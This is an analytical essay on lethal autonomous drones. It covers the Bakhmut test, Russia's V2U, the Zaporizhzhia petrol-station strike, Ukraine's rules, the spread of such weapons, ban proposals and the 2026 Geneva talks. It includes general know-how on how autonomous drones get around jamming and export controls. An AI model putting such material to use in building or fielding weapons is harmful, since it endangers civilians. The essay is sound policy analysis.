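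Kyiv has not confirmed the test. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* pointed out that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence that soldiers had died in this way. He also has an interest in saying that his industry's drones attacked by themselves, as STM had in denying that its drone did. Small Wars Journal reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step.

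Still, it would be an odd story to invent, because it embarrasses a government that denies having such weapons and the result he claims is modest. Ten drones accounted for perhaps three targets, and he said "we never implemented it more widely". One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown drones work better with a person in charge. That fits the numbers, although the army may have had other reasons to stop, including its own rules.

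### A drone without a radio

Russia's V2U is an attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 km, or over 100 km with a petrol engine. CSIS judges that with the V2U, Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". It would be Russia's first such system, and the evidence that it is autonomous comes from wreckage.

The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could at least partly control them. Those intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other way to communicate with the outside. They had a computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software, which according to CSIS lets the drone search for targets and choose among them.

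This partly solves the problem that made the Libyan wreckage so hard to judge, because a drone without a radio can't be operated manually in flight. Nobody could have approved its individual attack, whatever its maker says later. The missing radio doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, though, because plenty of older weapons fly to fixed coordinates without contact with their crew. CSIS bases that part of the claim on the onboard computer, Ukrainian analysis of the software and the drones' behaviour in flight.

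The most striking account of their behaviour is weaker evidence than CSIS suggests. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones selected their targets and even decided as a group. But V2Us still had modems at the time, before the interceptions of June and July, so an operator could have seen the same vehicles and civilians and redirected the drones.

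CSIS is more careful about swarming, one of the abilities the 2021 article attributed to the Kargu-2. V2Us have flown in formations of six or seven, and when air defences shot one down, the others dodged and regrouped. The drones have coloured markings on their wings, which may help them recognize each other through their cameras, but CSIS says this is an inference it cannot confirm.

CSIS bases all of this on open sources and interviews, and the people who took the wrecks apart work for a country at war with Russia, which gives them an obvious reason to make Russian weapons sound alarming. But someone else with access to the wrecks could check the finding about the modems.

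### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. The Insider names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

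According to them, people had programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station and, once it got close, to pick the exact target itself. That target was most likely propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognize. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building.

The investigators had several kinds of evidence:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas.
- The drone that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was sending radio signals, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes.
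- Each of the two wrecks that Ukrainian officials showed to reporters contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia identified it from photographs.
- The data on the computer had no encryption. Investigators could see images of the terrain, which the drone used to find its way, and code that showed what kinds of object it would attack.

The code shows what the software was for, so it is surely better proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than the Nvidia computer, which Bondar called "the best proof." The computer's presence shows only that a drone could run such software, since Nvidia sells the same computer to students and start-ups, and Ukrainian intelligence has found one in a Russian cruise missile. No one has produced anything comparable to the code for the Kargu-2s in Libya.

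The drone that killed the three people exploded, and Meduza points out that its wreckage does not appear in the Times article. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the readable data came from that drone and how much came from unexploded drones of the same type. No one outside the Ukrainian investigation has published an analysis of the code. But the conclusion about the type of drone does not depend on one damaged example, because Ukraine had found similar wrecks before 6 July and says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

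People had chosen the city, the petrol station and the type of object, so the drone only had to choose a tank within a small area. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool". The drone still went beyond last-mile guidance, because nobody looked at the scene and marked the tank. It is most like the Harpy, but it searched for a familiar shape instead of a radar signal, and did so in a city.

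The Zaporizhzhia drone was therefore an autonomous weapon, but an anti-materiel one. The three people died because it flew into a wall near them, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have done the same. So far as anyone knows, it was not searching for people, so it did not cross the red line of the 2021 article. The drones in the test near Bakhmut, by contrast, were to attack anything they found in an area, including people. That would cross the red line, but the evidence is one man's secondhand account.

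### Ukraine's rule and Fedorov's test

Officially, Ukraine does not have weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Its rule on the subject is harder to pin down, because the published versions differ:

- Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, that would ban last-mile guidance, which Ukrainian pilots use every day.
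- Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which would leave drones free to attack objects.
- UNITED24 Media says that the Defence Ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. It adds that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" for deploying autonomous weapons.

The last version best fits what Ukrainian forces do, since a pilot who marks a target on the screen has verified it. It remains unclear how firm the rule is. Other officials at the embassy's press event said the government was talking with defence companies about loosening it.

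Fedorov's account suggests that Ukraine had already gone further. He told Kramer in late July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, but had not put it into mass production. Fedorov had run the Defence Ministry for six months, so he was in a far better position to know than Kokhanovskyy, and he spoke on the record. He too had something to gain, since he named this weapon among the technologies he might work on if he went into business.

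Fedorov did not say what the drones hit, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from the tests. If the targets were fuel tanks or radars, the rule as Tom's Hardware describes it would allow the strikes. UNITED24 Media's version would prohibit them unless the ministry exempts tests. Fedorov's statement is good evidence that Ukraine has used an autonomous weapon in combat, but it does not indicate that the weapon was aimed at people.

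Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the rule matters less than it seems to. He told UNITED24 Media that human-in-the-loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a machine that is faster and carries more authority. The soldier who sees a square around something he cannot make out faces this pressure. But he can still decide not to attack, or break off the attack while the link lasts, which nobody could do with the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut.

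### Five years of firsts

New Scientist's headline said "for the first time", although newspapers had announced the same thing about Libya five years earlier. Tom's Hardware's headline also calls the test near Bakhmut the first autonomous killing of humans, but the article adds a "perhaps". Small Wars Journal writes that the test, if confirmed, would be the "first publicly reported use" of such weapons against people. That is wrong as worded, because the UN panel's account of Libya was public in 2021 and the press had reported it as such a use. Bondar makes a narrower and more defensible claim about Zaporizhzhia, that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

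Neither the Tom's Hardware article nor the Small Wars Journal article mentions Libya, so neither rejects the case on its merits. The omission is weak evidence about what happened near Tripoli, partly because reporters like to present events as firsts. But it does show that the 2021 claim had not become accepted fact. If the Kargu-2 attacks had been as well documented as Russell and his co-authors believed, someone would probably have had to explain why a 2024 test was news.

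The first reader to comment under the Tom's Hardware article brought up the Kargu-2 and suggested that Ukraine might instead be the first case in which the people who launched the drones had admitted it. That description is more accurate than the headlines but still slightly overstated, since Kokhanovskyy did not launch the drones.

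## Spread to other states and armed groups, and the attempt at a ban

Russia and Ukraine built their autonomous drones during a large war. In 2021, Russell, Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark had made the broader forecast that such weapons would spread easily on the arms market. A government can buy them, a workshop can assemble them from parts, and an armed group might do either.

### Sales to states

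Armies are buying more loitering munitions. According to the *October drone digest* from Shephard, a defence trade news publisher, annual world spending on them will grow nearly 50-fold between 2020 and 2029, and France and Lithuania are among the countries moving to buy them. Shephard's *August drone digest* reports new programmes in Sweden and Germany and a shift in Europe towards larger rolling contracts.

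These figures cover every kind of loitering munition, and with most of them an operator approves the attack. Spending could therefore grow 50-fold without any army acquiring a weapon that picks out people by itself.

The best-documented transfer of a Kargu is still the one to Libya. Russell, who wrote the World Economic Forum article on home-made weapons, used it as his example of an arms company supplying "non-state actors". But the drones went to the UN-recognized government, although militias did much of its fighting. The transfer is better evidence that a state will break an embargo when it wants to than that terrorists can buy a Kargu.

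STM is still looking for customers. In September 2026 it was exhibiting in Poland, South Africa and Azerbaijan, according to Savunma Günlüğü's *STM, Millî Savunma Teknolojileriyle Üç Kıtada Gücünü Sergiliyor* (2026), a Turkish article illustrated with a Kargu swarm. Exhibiting at an arms fair does not show that STM made a sale, and even a signed contract would not show whether the customer got software that can attack without an operator, which STM says it does not offer.

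Many states are developing the weapons themselves instead. Russell (2022) counted more than a dozen working on highly capable versions. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes a Chinese mothership aircraft that can carry 100 autonomous drones, and Replicator, an American programme to field thousands of uncrewed systems. Replicator had reportedly delivered only hundreds by August 2025. The technology has spread to more states, but there is little public evidence that they got it through the arms trade, as had been forecast.

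### Parts and software

The forecast is more accurate about components. Scientific American reports that commercially available drones can use image recognition to home in on a target and blow it up. Russell told the magazine that a system able to find and kill a person is "a graduate-student project". Much of the underlying software is free. Mind Matters pointed out in 2018 that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had released their machine-learning tools for anyone to use.

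Export controls work best on things that few companies make and few civilians need, such as enriched uranium. Many companies make cameras, flight controllers and small computers for civilian use. The United States has restricted chip exports to Russia since 2022, yet the drones from Zaporizhzhia contained an Nvidia computer that students also buy. Customs officers can't easily tell a robotics club from a front company, and code can be sent online without passing through customs.

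But a kit of parts only becomes a working weapon once someone has trained the software on pictures of the right targets and made it cope with smoke, bad light and camouflage. If the account of the test near Bakhmut is right, even ten quadcopters built by professionals for that front hit only about three things.

### Armed groups and criminals

Armed groups have taken up drones quickly. Project Ploughshares reported in late 2025 that such groups had used them in conflicts in at least nine African countries. The Washington Post reported, in a passage Russell quotes, that Iran's Quds Force had trained militants to modify commercial drones. In 2021, attackers tried to kill Iraq's prime minister with drones.

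Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures cited in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The figure does not separate the army's drones from those of its paramilitary opponents, and NPR notes that people still control such drones, though very remotely. The figure is therefore strong evidence of the spread of drones, but it provides no evidence about the spread of autonomous weapons.

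Anna Hehir of FLI told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even make, including for individuals and criminal groups. She may be right that this is possible, but no attack in which a machine chose the target has been well documented as the work of an armed group or gang. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says activists themselves believe that armed drones have struck independently only in select instances and have not been widely rolled out. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, since few countries take wrecks apart as thoroughly as Ukraine does.

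Russell's point that small groups may as well fly their drones by hand explains much of this. A group fighting police or a poorly equipped army also faces much less jamming than a Ukrainian pilot does. Russell made an exception for assassination. A drone without a radio link gives investigators no signal to trace, so an assassin with a single drone could have a use for autonomy even though a militia might not.

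### Why numbers might grow without limit

Without pilots, the only limit on an attack is how many drones the attacker can build, charge and launch. Russell expected swarms that could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions. According to a Future of Life Institute podcast with Russell and Kallenborn, this depends on whether industry can mass-produce the weapons and engineers can make them very small.

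The first is easier to meet than it sounded in 2017. If the quadcopters near Bakhmut did hit two soldiers for every ten launched, hitting 10,000 people at that rate would take 50,000 drones. Ukraine alone contracted for nearly 2 million in 2024, so a state at war could clearly afford that many. The rate comes from one small test on a thinly held front, so it is a poor guide to an attack on a crowd, which would probably need fewer drones.

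Making the weapons smaller is harder. Russell wrote in 2022 that a fully autonomous quadcopter had to be about 50 cm across to carry its processor and battery. He thought special-purpose chips could reduce this to a few centimetres, which is the size of the weapons in his scenario of a million in a shipping container. The drones known from Ukraine are far larger. Without miniaturization, an attacker needs a fleet of lorries and a launch site, and is much easier to notice.

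Russell also pointed to aerial displays in which more than 3,000 small drones fly together. These displays show that a small crew can launch thousands of drones. But the drones carry lights instead of explosives, and a central computer steers them along planned routes, so they don't have to search for anything.

No known attack comes close to the forecast. In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian bomber bases in Operation Spiderweb, but according to Project Ploughshares, people chose the targets and software only completed the approach. The largest reported attack in which software chose the targets seems to be the test with ten quadcopters. Three years after the film, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* questioned the mass-destruction claim, given how cheap and feasible the weapons were said to be. By December 2026, nine years had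 passed since the film without a known attack of that kind. This does not refute a forecast without a date, but "inevitably" was too strong a word.

### Scharre's assumptions against the record

Scharre had said that the film depended on four assumptions, one of which was that governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction. Governments now produce small armed drones by the million, which is more than most people expected in 2017. But these are mainly piloted weapons for killing soldiers and destroying equipment, and no government is known to have built a stockpile for killing a city's population. Scharre was right to doubt that governments would build drones for that purpose, but his argument is less reassuring now that they mass-produce small armed ones.

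Scharre also denied that people would be defenceless, listing jamming and hacking among the possible countermeasures. Jamming has worked well enough against ordinary drones that armies accept the weight of a fibre-optic cable to avoid it. But neither method does much against a drone that carries no radio and navigates by comparing the ground with stored images.

Nets are the nearest thing to his chicken wire. Both armies hang them over supply roads, where they catch some drones, but pilots look for gaps and one drone can tear a hole for the next. Interceptor drones are useful against long-range attack drones, which fly for hours and give the defender time to react, but a soldier has only a few seconds when a quadcopter appears over a trench. Fedorov's casualty figure suggests that many drones get through, although it does not show how many the defenders stop. Buildings still help, as in Zaporizhzhia,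 but the defences are patchy and work worst for people in the open.

Scharre trusted governments to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists. He seems to have underestimated how often governments arm such groups on purpose. The Quds Force, for example, deliberately shared its expertise with militants. Still, nobody has shown that a state has given an armed group even one weapon that selects people as targets, let alone thousands of such weapons.

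Scharre's doubts look strongest on the remaining assumption, that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He expected armed groups' drone attacks to grow, and drones have since become ordinary equipment for such groups, but none is known to have launched thousands at once. Ukraine's attack with 117 drones was carried out by a state at war, and it was still far smaller than the attacks in the film.

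### What the authors asked for

Russell, Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark wanted an immediate halt to the use of lethal autonomous weapons and a treaty to make the halt permanent, as Tangermann reported. According to Gadgets 360, they thought it was too late for a pre-emptive treaty but might not be too late to act. They agreed with the Red Cross, which wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". Such a ban would not cover missile defences or radar-hunting drones.

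Russell also proposed technical measures in the World Economic Forum article. He wanted piloted weapons designed with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that a software update could not make them autonomous. Armies would probably object to this more than to anything else he proposed, because a warhead that needs a radio command would defeat the purpose of last-mile guidance unless the pilot had armed it earlier.

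Under his rules, makers of civilian drones would check who their customers are, program the drones to stay out of certain areas (geofencing), and build in hardware kill switches. Governments would watch for anyone stockpiling parts, much as they watch uranium and industrial chemicals, and professional societies would forbid members to write software that can choose to kill people. Someone able to write targeting software could probably remove a geofence. Customer checks are more promising, because makers would only have to catch orders for tens of thousands of drones.

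### Objections to a ban

TIME's *The world must keep 'killer robots' from forever changing how we fight* presents the military case against a treaty. It argues that a ban would require countries to give up a tool that might save lives, and that cheaters would build it anyway, just as some despots still use chemical weapons. If the weapon proved decisive, a treaty that disarmed only law-abiding states would be the worst possible outcome. The article also objects to banning something that did not yet exist. That objection is now out of date, but the war in Ukraine has made the other arguments more persuasive, because autonomy gets around the jamming that both armies rely on.

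Tegmark, in The Next Web (2021), replied that the dominant military powers had the most to lose. These weapons would be "small, cheap and light like smartphones", so weaker countries and armed groups could afford them too. The argument is a good one for the United States, which has more to lose in expensive ships and aircraft than any other country. It is less likely to convince Ukraine, which is fighting a larger army with cheap drones.

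Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) answered that a ban limited to weapons that target people would hardly change what most armies did, because few used such weapons. The campaign also had a precedent in the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. But Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left because they fear Russia. A mine ban is also easier to police, because an inspector can recognize a mine, while a legal drone may differ from an illegal one only in a setting.

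Other disagreements are about morality. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong, and that better technology cannot fix this. The commenter who doubted the mass-destruction claim thought that a weapon should not be rejected because designing it involves hard moral choices, and that opponents had to show designers would choose worse than the alternatives. If Hinds is right, even a drone that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would be unacceptable, so evidence about accuracy could not settle their disagreement.

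### The talks in Geneva

States had discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a decision, and in November 2025 a large majority backed a resolution on autonomous weapons. Such resolutions are not binding, and Project Ploughshares found the 2025 resolution more muted than the one before.

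In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned in a joint statement that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", the targeting of people by machines. Al-Monitor (2026) added that, according to experts, there was still no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people. In 2021 Russell and his co-authors had declared that this line had already been crossed.

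The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. An Irish-led group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting. The United States preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with the existing laws of war. Seven countries, including Austria and Mexico, wanted a treaty negotiated within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

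All 128 parties had to agree. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. The others had to carry on informally. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Israel and Turkey, where the Kargu is made, also resisted binding rules.

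Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the last night:

- On Friday afternoon the draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- After several concessions to Russia and the United States, this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
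- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia reportedly refused the word "negotiate" because its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept it. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, blames both Russia and the United States. Russia blocked agreement at the end, but its acceptance might not have been enough, given what the United States had proposed.

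The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts is to report back in 2028. The instrument may be binding, but any country can still prevent that. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. In a statement quoted by Løvold, Tegmark called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". He told the Associated Press that states had settled for talking "while these weapons enable atrocities."

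Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will now have to negotiate it elsewhere, as the campaigners against mines did in the 1990s. Without the consensus rule, a willing majority could finish a text that Russia and the United States dislike. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and those two would probably stay out.
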